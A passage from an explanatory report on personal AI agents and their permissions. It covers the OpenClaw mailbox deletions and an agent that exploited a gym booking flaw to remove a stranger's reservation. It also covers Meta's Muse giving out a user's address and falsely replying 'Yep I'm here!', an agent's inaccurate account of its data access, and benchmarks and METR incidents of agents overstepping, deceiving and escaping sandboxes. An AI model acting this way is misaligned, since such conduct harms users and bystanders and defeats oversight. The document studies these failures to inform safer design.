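Yue's order depended on the model remembering it, whereas a permission enforced by other software would apply even if the model forgot. OpenClaw's developers draw the same distinction in their security documentation, where they call safety instructions in the system prompt "soft guidance only".

OpenClaw had an enforced check before Yue lost control of her inbox. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), in a version dated 21 February, describes a safeguard on the user's computer that lets a command run only if the settings allow it and the user approves whenever the settings require approval. The June version lists five modes, which the last column of this table applies to the mailbox.

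| Mode | What the software does | A command that bins Yue's mail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deny | Blocks every command | Blocked, but so are the searches, so Yue gets no suggestions |
| Allowlist | Runs only commands on the user's list | Blocked, if the list covers searching and nothing else |
| Ask | Runs listed commands and asks the user about the rest | Waits for Yue's answer, if binning is not on the list |
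| Auto | Runs listed commands and sends the rest to an automatic reviewer, then to a person if necessary | Depends on the reviewer |
| Full | Runs every command without asking | Runs |

Yue's settings are not public. By May, at least, the default was to run commands without approval prompts, and the developers called this intentional.

The "ask" mode would have prevented the deletions only with a carefully written list of approved programs. The commands in Yue's screenshot used one program to work with Gmail, and a user who puts that whole program on the list also approves moving emails to the bin. The June version lets users limit an entry to particular uses of a program, such as searching. A user who doesn't know this might approve every search by hand, lose patience, and choose "allow always".

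If the software needs an answer but can't show anyone the prompt, it refuses the command by default. In the early design of Electric Elves, by contrast, Friday made the decision itself after five minutes without an answer. Refusing is the better choice for old email, because deleting it isn't urgent.

Yue could also have avoided the problem without any prompts by giving the agent less access. It only needed to read her mail to make the suggestions she wanted. Google allows users to give a program read-only access to Gmail, and an agent with that access can't delete anything.

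After the incident, the agent told Yue it had saved her instruction to memory as a "hard rule" to show the plan, get approval, and then act. A note on disk should last longer than a chat message, but it is still text that the model has to read and follow.

### Undoing and stopping

A bin protects the user even if nobody foresaw the mistake or noticed it in time. Yue could recover her mail regardless of why the agent had ignored her, though a bin would not help if the agent also emptied it.

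A stop command, by contrast, limits how far a mistake spreads. If the agent was deleting 50 messages a minute, a stop that worked at 6:01 would have saved 100 messages by 6:03, and more by the time Yue reached her computer. Even an observer, the least involved user role that Feng and colleagues describe, has an emergency off switch, but Yue did not have a working one on her phone.

A reliable stop command has to reach the software that runs the agent's loop, without depending on the model to obey it. According to CoClaw, OpenClaw's documentation already described plain phrases such as "stop" as a way to interrupt the agent, but Yue never sent that word alone. The software may have recognised only certain exact phrases, in which case it would have passed her messages to the model as ordinary text. Users in a panic won't look up the correct wording, and with a stop button they wouldn't need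 to.

### A place on a gym waiting list

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on another OpenClaw user, whom it called Andrew. He works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. He had asked his assistant to book one of his gym's popular morning classes. The assistant was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Willison (2026). It told him that it had found a flaw in the booking software and could reserve classes much further ahead than the gym allowed.

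Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the assistant could move him to the top, according to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*. The assistant removed the person in first place, calling this a test, and told Andrew that he was now third. When he asked it to put the person back, it said that it couldn't and that the person would have to rejoin the list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. The assistant apologised, and Andrew had it write to the software company about the flaw.

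The person the agent removed has not come forward. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, nothing in the account suggests that anyone told them why they had lost their place, and they would have had to rejoin at the back of the line.

Andrew had never told his assistant to leave other people's bookings alone, so it had not forgotten a rule. He called the incident a "warning signal to use it responsibly". Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* questions how he could have used it responsibly, since hardly anyone would think to ask for a gym class "without hacking anything".

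TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class was* describes a sentence of this kind that its writer now adds to his own prompts, telling the agent to use only options open to an ordinary user, leave other people's bookings alone, and ask before doing anything irreversible. He admits that this won't solve the wider problem. The part about irreversible actions is probably the most useful, because the user doesn't have to predict what the agent might try. But the agent has to know beforehand that an action is irreversible, and Andrew's assistant only told him the removal was irreversible after he had asked it to undo it.

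Andrew had also asked only whether a move was possible. The assistant could have told him that the one way it had found might take away someone else's place. The class was days away, so waiting for his reply would have done almost no harm. Instead, the stranger lost their place and Andrew moved up one position in the queue.

An approval prompt would have been less reliable here than in the mailbox case. It might have shown Andrew a technical request to a booking site, with no sign that the reservation belonged to somebody else. If he had understood the request and approved it, the agent would have acted within its authority, but the stranger would still have lost the place. The booking software should have protected other members, because it could have blocked the cancellation whatever Andrew approved or his assistant tried. A stop command would have been useless, since the assistant had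 finished before Andrew heard about it.

The details come from ABC's report, which other outlets retold. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, also relies on it. Two incidents are too few to show how often agents exceed their authority, but *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that they did so in 19.2% of test runs in one benchmark.

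### Later changes, and the reply that users gave too much access

It is hard to tell which of OpenClaw's later changes were a response to Yue's experience. Command approvals and saving notes before compaction both predated it. In September, OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* advised users to choose a strong model as a first layer of protection and to keep enforced limits for any damage they "would not accept on a bad day". That advice concerns attacks but applies equally to an agent's own mistakes. Users still had to switch on sandboxing.

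A later version of OpenClaw's *Security* page says the program "ships with conservative defaults". The defaults it describes mostly control who can reach the agent, for example by requiring unknown senders to complete a pairing step before the agent will process their messages. They would not have helped Yue, whose agent was supposed to take orders only from her.

People often blame such incidents on users giving their agents too much access. ASD advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person review and approve their actions. Yue largely accepted the criticism, calling the incident a "rookie mistake" and saying that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident. The criticism is fair in her case, because the agent only needed to read mail but could also delete it. But if a director of alignment can make this mistake,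 many other users will too, and most of them will probably keep the default settings.

The reply is less convincing about the gym. Booking a class seems like the kind of low-risk task that ASD recommends, and Andrew never knowingly gave his assistant the power to cancel other people's places. He did have one warning, though: before he asked about the waiting list, the assistant had told him that it could get around the gym's booking limit.

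## Meta's Muse, 2026: a keyboard sold under an "Always" permission

Summer Yue's order to wait was a line of text that her agent could lose. Muse, the assistant that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, uses separate software to enforce its user's permissions. But less than three weeks after the launch, it arranged for a stranger to visit the home of a user, Matt Robb, who didn't know anyone was coming. The cause was a permission Robb had given that covered more than he realised, rather than a lost instruction.

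### How Muse enforces permissions

In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) explains that each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that also stores the user's data. Other users' agents can't reach the machine, and it keeps running after the user closes the app. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it.

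According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whatever is about to leave the machine against existing authorisation policies. When Muse tries to send an email, Sentinel can let it through if the user has given Muse standing permission to send mail. Without that permission, the user may get an approval prompt.

Muse also works without seeing some of the most sensitive data. AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* describes how the model handles stand-ins for the user's passwords, and a separate program swaps in the real ones as a request leaves the machine. Link, a service run by the payment company Stripe, issues a one-time card number for each purchase the user approves. Muse never has the user's real passwords or card number, so it can't leak them. But it needs the user's address to arrange a delivery or a pickup, so only the permission check protects the address.

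Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) sets out the permissions in more detail. Muse needs the user's approval for every purchase. For other tasks, the user can let Muse act without asking and decide how long that permission lasts. The user can also let Muse read email but not send it, and choose how often it checks in. Muse records everything it has done and plans to do, and every permission the user has approved.

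These rules are stricter about buying than about selling. Muse would need approval to buy a second-hand keyboard for $15, but with a standing permission it could apparently sell one without asking. This makes some sense, because a purchase spends the user's money. But a private sale can bring a stranger to the door who expects to meet the seller, while an online purchase usually brings only a courier.

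### The sale

Robb let Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in late September, including one for a Logitech MX Keys Mini keyboard. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes the keyboard's sale using screenshots Robb posted, which show a listed price of CA$15. Robb described the price Muse accepted as "lowball". Mint reports an offer of $600, which is hard to reconcile with that listing.

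Messages from Robb's account gave the buyer a place to collect the keyboard. The buyer replied that he would try to come that night and would write before setting off. He later said he would come between 8 and 10 pm. He reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages, including a photo of the entrance, but nobody came down. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

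Muse then apologised to the buyer from Robb's account and offered to try again another day. It told Robb only after that. Its message began "Bad news on the MX Keys Mini pickup", according to Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address*. Muse also suggested changing the automatic replies so that they would not claim he was home without confirming it. Robb told it never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him.

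At first Robb said that he had approved neither the deal nor the sharing of his address. SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* explains that he added to this account after going through the records with Meta's team. During setup, Muse had asked for permission to send automatic messages to Marketplace buyers, either once or always, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing a pickup address he had entered himself. He had expected Muse to ask him again before accepting any particular offer.

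This explains how the buyer got the address, and probably also the "Yep I'm here!". It explains the price less well, because a template can give every buyer the same address, but accepting a low offer means judging that offer. Neither Robb nor Meta has published the records that would show how Muse did so.

### Five decisions under one permission

The sale involved at least five decisions: whether to answer the buyer, what price to accept, whether to give out the address, when the buyer should come, and whether to tell him that Robb was there. Muse acted on each by sending a message, so a permission to send messages could cover all five, although they carry very different risks.

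| Decision | What it could cost | Whether it can be undone | Whether one consent could cover it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer the buyer | A wrong detail about the keyboard | Yes, with a correction | Yes |
| Accept a price | The gap between that price and what Robb would have taken | Until the handover, though the buyer may be annoyed | Yes, down to a minimum that Robb sets |
| Give the address | Usually nothing; at worst, a dangerous visitor | No | For one buyer at a time, once there is a deal |
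| Agree on a time | A wasted trip for the buyer and a bad rating for Robb | Until the buyer sets off | Only for hours when Robb has said he will be in |
| State that Robb is there | A longer wait for the buyer | A correction ends the wait but doesn't give back the lost time | No, because the agent has to know that it is true |

Answering buyers' questions is the best use of a standing permission, because sellers get the same few questions about every item and a wrong answer is easy to correct. Meta (2026) added AI replies to buyers' questions on Marketplace in March, six months before it launched Muse.

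A seller can set price limits in advance, as users of the Kasbah marketplace did in the 1990s, but the agent must then respect them. The Los Angeles Times reports that Muse seemingly suggested Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item, and that Meta acknowledged the error. Clearer permissions wouldn't have prevented that mistake, since the limit was already clear. A program that checked the price in each outgoing message against the minimum might have caught it.

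Sharing the address was the decision that most needed separate approval. Facebook itself advises users to meet in a public, well-lit place and not to share their home address, according to Motor1's *'Reached Right Into My Car'*. Many people ignore this advice because home pickup is convenient, and Robb had put his pickup address on his Marketplace profile. But letting one buyer come to the door is different from giving the address to anyone who asks about a keyboard. Robb lives in a building with security, and he pointed out that the visit could have been much worse for someone more vulnerable.

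Meta has since recommended a rule that would cover this case. When it released Muse Wonder, a newer model for agents, in October, it advised that a person should confirm irreversible actions, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). Giving a stranger an address is irreversible because the stranger can't be made to forget it. An agent that applied the rule only to payments and deletions could still share an address without asking.

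The pickup time depended on whether Robb would be at home and willing to come downstairs, which only he knew. Muse had a good opportunity to ask him, because the buyer had promised to write before setting off and a delay until then would have done almost no harm. If Robb hadn't answered by the time the buyer wanted to leave, Muse could have told the buyer that the pickup was not confirmed. The buyer would have stayed at home, and Robb could still have sold the keyboard later.

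No permission could have made Muse's reply, "Yep I'm here!", true. The Friday agents in Electric Elves could estimate where their users were, though this took away some of the users' privacy. Muse had no such information, so it needed an answer from Robb before it could say anything about where he was. The buyer waited another 11 minutes after the false reply, though he might have stayed that long anyway.

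Splitting the permission five ways doesn't require five prompts. When the buyer was ready to come, Muse could have asked Robb to approve the price, address and time in one question: "Sell the keyboard to this buyer for $12, with pickup at your address between 8 and 10 tonight?"

Suppose a seller has ten items, six people ask about each one, and the agent sends each person four messages. Asking before every message would mean 240 prompts, while a standing permission for messages would mean none. Asking once per sale would mean ten prompts, each when the seller's answer matters. A choice between "once" and "always" doesn't let the seller pick once per sale, and many sellers would probably choose "always" after the first few prompts.

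### Meta's reply

Meta's first public response came from David Singleton, who works on Muse. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Singleton said he had contacted Robb to investigate. Singleton also said that in earlier cases of this kind, the company had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had "correctly asked for permission". Robb disagreed, saying that Muse asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer had arrived.

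Both statements could be true, since Muse had asked for permission during setup and Robb was talking about the sale. After the review, Meta maintained that no privacy control had been breached and promised to make the permission prompt clearer, as SMARTmania and Mint report.

Meta's claim about privacy controls is probably correct, even though the company was judging its own product. Robb had also seen the records, and he accepted that the disclosure resulted from the permission he had granted. But the claim only establishes that Muse stayed within its settings. Sentinel presumably let the messages through because a permission covered them. This kind of enforcement protects a user when the agent departs from the settings, but not when the user has misunderstood them.

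It is harder to say whether Muse exceeded its authority. That depends on whether Robb's explicit permission to send automatic messages clearly implied permission to accept offers. In Meta's favour, he had put the agent in charge of selling things, which normally involves accepting offers, and he had written a pickup address into a template for buyers. But a person who lets an assistant answer messages has not obviously let it make agreements. Few people would think that an employer who tells a new receptionist to reply to all enquiries has given permission to sell the furniture.

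A prompt that spelled out the consequences would have helped, for example "Muse will accept offers and give buyers your pickup address without asking you." Robb says he misunderstood the permission, so he might well have refused one worded like that. The new wording will do less for people who tap through prompts without reading them. If the only choices are still "once" and "always", careful readers will also be left with the same two unsatisfactory options.

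None of this would have shown the buyer that he was dealing with software. He couldn't tell which messages came from a person, and he blamed Robb for all of them. Robb suggested labeling automatic replies "Sent By Muse", which would have given the buyer a reason to doubt the 9:27 message. The two later cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer bought something else.

### Gaps in other assistants' permissions

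Robb's permission was too broad. Other users had trouble that autumn because an approval step covered too little or because information went to the wrong place. Katherine Bindley reported several of the cases in a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished.

Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, uses an agent from a startup called Instinct, which she contacts through the iPhone's Messages app. After returning a swimsuit, she asked the agent to show her alternatives from the same shop. It sent her a link to approve its selection. She never approved it, but she received an email confirming that she had bought a bikini, and she couldn't cancel the order.

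Benning's explanation is that Instinct sends an approval link for anything involving a credit card, and the agent had paid with store credit. If she is right, the designers tied approval to the payment method instead of the purchase. People can also buy things with store credit, gift cards and loyalty points, so a list of payment methods is likely to miss some. Muse's rule that every purchase needs approval is better worded, but it too works only if the software recognises a store-credit order as a purchase.

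A few weeks earlier, Benning had asked Instinct to handle her dinner reservations during a trip to New York. It booked a table for a night when she had other plans, even though it already had that information. The restaurant's no-show fee was $50 a head. Benning had the agent cancel the booking and ask the restaurant to waive the fee, and the restaurant agreed. An approval step for card payments might not stop such a booking either, because the restaurant charges the fee only if the guests don't show up.

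Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, used two agents made with Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. One, which he called "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts. The other, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his company's Slack. In the autumn an employee alerted him to a message in a team Slack channel that contained his checking and savings balances, the costs of building work on a house, and regular charges such as Netflix and car insurance.

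Mac had thought his personal and work setups were separate. The agent had confused chat groups with similar names, and he later wrote that it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". The Grok Bot team told him they had fixed the problem.

Read-only access would have saved Summer Yue's emails, and it presumably kept Mac's money safe. It did not keep his balances private, because an agent that can read in one place and write in another can copy information between them. To prevent that, a permission has to limit where information may go as well as who may read it. A rule such as "bank data may appear only in messages to me" would have blocked the Slack message, no matter how similar the group names were.

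Permission to read email could also let an agent into accounts the user never connected, because many services confirm a user's identity by emailing a one-time code or a password-reset link. Meta says Muse ignores these codes and links in a connected email account. The user then has to enter the code by hand, which is a minor nuisance compared with letting an agent open any account tied to the mailbox.

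### Asking an agent what it can see

Meta recommends several checks to users, including asking Muse what it has access to. A dispute in September suggests that users should not rely on the answer. The journalist Jason Aten reported that Muse had seen his private messages although he had not turned on Full Disk Access, the Mac setting that Meta says Muse needs for this. When he asked how, Muse replied that it was syncing notifications from his device.

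Meta denied that this was possible. According to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, Singleton described several permission steps that even a bug in the app could not bypass, and said that Muse's account was inaccurate. Aten and Meta still disagree about what happened on his computer. If Meta is right, its agent gave a user a false explanation of how it had obtained his data.

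A log kept by separate software is better evidence, as it was when Robb and Meta went through his records. But it can show only what that software detects, and most users will look at it only after something has gone wrong. The operating system can add a check that doesn't depend on the agent's maker. The Los Angeles Times reports that on 2 October Apple said it would introduce new controls on the Mac because agents were getting broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding it.

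### Permission rules compared

Developers of three assistants divide decisions between the user and the agent differently in their published rules. In the table, Muse's rules come from Meta's UK announcement, OpenClaw's from its developers' documentation, and those for dots from Digital Trends' account of their Custom Rules.

| Assistant | What needs approval | How the user gives standing permission |
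| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse | Every purchase, and other sensitive actions such as sending email unless the user has already allowed them | Allows a type of task other than purchases, for a period the user chooses |
| Dots | Whatever the user has marked for manual approval | Lists actions the dot may perform independently; can also forbid actions altogether |
| OpenClaw | Nothing by default; in "ask" mode, any command that is not on the user's list | Adds a program to the list, or answers a prompt with "allow always" |

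Muse's rule on purchases is the only one in the table that the user cannot relax. It protects people who never open the settings, probably the majority, but could annoy someone who buys the same groceries every week. Dots leave more to the user. A careful user could perhaps forbid a dot from giving out an address, but would have to think of it beforehand.

A standing permission should also be easy to end. Muse lets users set how long one lasts, so Robb could have set his to expire after his one-day experiment. An expiry date would have stopped Muse from sending the same messages for months if he forgot about the permission, though it would not have prevented the pickup, which happened on the first day.

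Withdrawing an agent's access only prevents it from seeing more data in the future. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Los Angeles Times that an agent given access to a credit card can take in the card's whole transaction history within a second, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. For example, users can stop dots and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but that doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received.

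### Satisfied users and missing numbers

Many people were happy with these agents, including some whose agents made mistakes. Bindley reports that Shalini Dinesh of Austin let Muse organise her son's thirteenth birthday party at a paintball venue. Muse sent each parent a release form and advice on clothing, found restaurants that could deliver food suitable for the guests' allergies, and chose the goody bags. It also merged two children with the same first name on the guest list, so only one appeared to be coming. Dinesh found the mistake when she checked the list, and she corrected it.

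Benning said that Instinct worked perfectly 90% of the time. That is a casual estimate, but if it were exact, someone who gives the agent ten jobs a week would see one mistake a week. A success rate doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are. People might accept one a week if most were as minor as an unwanted bikini, but might not if even a few were as serious as a stranger at the door.

AI Central, citing Reuters, reports that employees who tested Muse before its launch had mixed results. One said it handled the itinerary and ground transport for a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Others saw it get around its guardrails and expose personal iCloud photos, and some saw its monitoring turn off without explanation. The monitoring failure is the most worrying, because software can enforce permissions only while it is running. Vishal Shah, a Meta executive, told Reuters that errors were inevitable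 but that his team had built every part of the system around safety, security and privacy.

All these cases are anecdotes, and nobody has published figures on how often they happen. Download counts do not show how many people let Muse sell anything, and Meta has not said how many complaints it has investigated. Reporters look for striking mishaps and companies promote their happiest customers, so neither provides a fair sample. Small errors, such as a child missing from a guest list, mostly go unrecorded.

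The stories also leave out people who decide against using an agent. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help but didn't trust Muse or dots with his email or bank details. Jesse Levey, a startup founder in the San Francisco Bay Area, wanted Muse to manage his three children's activities. He gave up because the information was scattered across text messages, WhatsApp, email, calendars and, by his estimate, "maybe like 65 different apps", and Muse would have needed access to all of them.

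## Tests of whether current agents stay within their authority and ask when they should

Unlike news reports, tests can measure how often agents exceed their authority, because researchers can give several agents the same tasks and check every run. A team from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill did this for 6,864 runs in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them.

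### How the test defines authority

Every task has what the team calls an authorization contract, which consists of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions the instruction does not authorise. The agent sees the instruction but not the list. An agent that takes any action on the list has exceeded its authority, even if it finishes the job.

In one task, the user wants help with a program that won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. A test that checked only whether the agent solved the problem would count this run as a success.

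A fixed list makes runs easy to score, but it misses overstepping the researchers did not foresee. The limits of an instruction can also be unclear. In another task, the user asked the AI agent to send a list of show dates to a booking agent, and it added the venue, city and ticket tier. A human checker marked this as going too far, but the language model that scored the runs did not. Their scores for authority differed in only 3 of the 100 runs they both scored.

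Zhang and colleagues drew on sources such as news reports and online forums to collect 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped its authority. They turned each case into a task and added 242 variants, for a total of 286 tasks. Every task puts some pressure on the agent. A request may be vague about where to stop, an old instruction may still seem to apply, or the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Some tasks contain so much ordinary material that the agent can lose an early instruction, as perhaps happened with Summer Yue's mailbox. In 118 tasks the pressure is malicious, such as a document containing instructions planted for the agent.

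No permission system blocked the forbidden actions, so the agent had to use its own judgement to avoid them. It could also ask the user, played by another language model, who approved proposals that fitted the task and refused any forbidden action.

### What went with fewer breaches

The team tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. They ran each model in three harnesses, which are the programs that run the model's loop and give it tools. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort and in the same harness. The table combines results from the three harnesses, and its last three columns also combine the two effort levels.

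| Model | Exceeded authority, low effort | Exceeded authority, high effort | Asked the user before finishing | Exceeded authority when it asked | Exceeded authority when it did not ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 17.0% | 13.9% | 43% | 12% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 16.2% | 19.6% | 46% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 19.7% | 19.6% | 8% | 2% | 21% |
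| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30% | 18% | 26% |

More reasoning made almost no difference overall to how often agents exceeded their authority, because it lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and raised it for Claude Sonnet 5. Being good at the task did not keep agents within their authority either. GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks, much like GPT-5.6 Sol, but exceeded its authority about 50% more often. Some agents exceeded their authority and still failed the task. For example, one user wanted a sales target that was somewhere in the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps.

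The agents were not clearly more careful when more was at stake. In matched pairs of tasks, they exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm, such as leaking private data, and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. In another set of pairs, they exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%). Developers train models to resist planted orders, but a vague request from the user's own phone doesn't look like an attack, which may explain the difference.

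Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the rest. Asking was still associated with a lower rate after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking prevented breaches, because agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to notice, and they would probably overstep less in those tasks anyway.

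Many of the questions also came too late. In 313 runs an agent both asked something and exceeded its authority, and in 214 of these it asked only after the first breach. The simulated user answered every question and never approved a forbidden action. A real user might be driving and unable to answer, or might say yes without reading the question.

### From a test rate to daily errands

If a user gives an agent five tasks a day, and the agent has an independent 19.2% chance of exceeding its authority on each, the chance of at least one breach a day is 1 − 0.808⁵, or about 66%. That chance is 43% with the best combination of model, effort and harness in the test, and 79% with the worst.

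Real users should expect fewer breaches than these figures suggest, because every task in the test came from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and contained a pressure to do it again. Most errands contain no such pressure. If one errand in 20 did, and the agent never overstepped in the others, five errands a day would produce a breach about every three weeks. The one in 20 is a guess, because the test does not measure how common these pressures are.

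Other differences could raise or lower the real rate. Many products enforce some permissions, and the test deliberately left out that enforcement. But runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so the test could not catch failures that develop over days.

Agents also tend to repeat a breach on the same task. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of their 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of a breach, about 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one. Only 24.3% did, because the breaches were concentrated in fewer sets. Many people give an assistant much the same errands each week, so the average rate may not describe what a particular user sees. One user might see no breaches for months while another sees the same one every week.

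### METR's collection of incidents

Records of real use could give a better estimate if they were complete. METR, which evaluates AI models, has collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. (The 286 tasks are also based on 44 cases, but this is a coincidence.) *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades each of METR's cases for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Examples of overreach in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) include breaking out of a sandbox and getting around safeguards.

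The word "knowingly" makes this category narrower than exceeding authority. Muse's sale of Matt Robb's keyboard probably doesn't qualify, since nothing published suggests the agent had any sign that he wanted to approve the offer first.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if they had looked more closely. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

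The collection doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because of how METR chose the cases. METR picked 18 that it found most interesting from more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

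### Missed questions and needless ones

An agent may need to ask for permission to act, or for a fact it lacks. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants remember the way their users like to interact, treats these separately. An agent could be good at one and bad at the other. For example, it might ask what time dinner should start and then pay a deposit without permission.

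A fair test of whether agents ask when they should has to count the questions an agent needed to ask but didn't, as well as the unnecessary ones it asked. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Apple and Ohio State University, counts both. It gives agents 130 incomplete requests from an invented iPhone user, Jordan Avery, and a history of 3,051 things he had done on his phone. When he says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in his past reservations, but it has to ask him for the time and the number of guests.

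Ning and colleagues calculate two scores based on the details that only the user can supply. Recall is the share of these details that the agent asked for, and precision is the share of the agent's questions that obtained one. An agent that asks Jordan for the time and the name of the restaurant scores 50% on both, losing recall because it didn't ask for the number of guests and precision because it should have known the restaurant.

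All seven agents in the test asked too little. Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall, at 44%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash the lowest, at 11%. Precision was between 60% and 77%, so many of the questions they did ask were unnecessary. Claude Opus 5 met 92% of the criteria for carrying out the requested actions but got every detail right in only 48% of tasks. Adding a separate phase for questions raised recall and the success rate but lowered precision.

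In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in programming and database work. They put three to five gaps or contradictions into each of 300 tasks. One task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to work out for itself what to ask, it solved 39%, the best result of the four models.

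Their main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either one is low. An agent that fills four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The best score was 57.5%, again by Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks. Training may help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking well, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. The gains carried over from one kind of work to the other.

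Newer models do not ask much more reliably than the early-2026 models in that test. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated.

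Asking a question can even make the agent fail if the user gives a bad answer. In one of these tasks, the agent asked which year the user meant. Four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent succeeded when it didn't ask.

Agents respond better when the user tells them to check. On tasks that involved taking an action, they asked in 78% of cases when the user had wanted to review it first, and in 16% when the user had told them to go ahead. This fits the advice in *AM-Bench* (2026) that users state which data an agent may open, what it may do, and which changes need approval. The paper found that agents seldom ask when the limits of a task are unclear, but it did not test how well its advice works.

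An agent that always asked would be no better. *AgentAbstain* (2026) therefore guards against needless caution by pairing tasks in which the agent should hold back with variants in which it should act. Most of these scores still count every missing detail equally, though. Failing to ask about a seating preference lowers the score as much as failing to ask about a nut allergy, whereas the thresholds in LookOut depended on how much harm a mistake would do. Ask-F1 and the scores in iPrefBench also don't account for how long the user takes to reply, so an agent's score doesn't drop if it leaves three people waiting in a meeting room.

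### Predicting what the user would say

If an agent could predict its user's answers, it could ask fewer questions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried this for permission to share personal data. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine they were training a personal assistant and to decide, for example, whether a tax program could have their Social Security number. Participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied once, with the assistant asking again next time.

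The researchers tested their predictions on 7,563 "always" and "never" answers from 181 of the participants. One method, collaborative filtering, found people whose past choices resembled the user's and predicted that the user would choose as they did. The other gave a language model the user's earlier answers, along with facts such as their age group and how much they valued privacy. A combined version also gave the language model the most confident predictions from collaborative filtering.

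Collaborative filtering was right 83.3% of the time, the language model 84.4%, and the combination 85.1%. Adding data from similar users improved on the language model's predictions from the user's own answers by less than one percentage point. A program that predicted "always" every time would have been right about 69% of the time. The combination did slightly worse than that for users with no earlier answers, at 66.9%, but reached 77.7% once it had a user's answers for one to four tasks.

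Wu and colleagues also let the program abstain when its confidence was low. Its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it made predictions for only 25.9% of requests. For every 1,000 requests, an assistant that followed every prediction would make about 149 mistakes and never ask the user. One that followed only the confident predictions would make about 15 mistakes but ask the user 741 times.

The predictions were perfect for 13% of users but right only 49% of the time for one person. That person generally shared data about travel, health and the home but refused to share it for finance, shopping and social life, and the program kept applying the pattern from one group of topics to the other.

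### Whether a predicted consent is a consent

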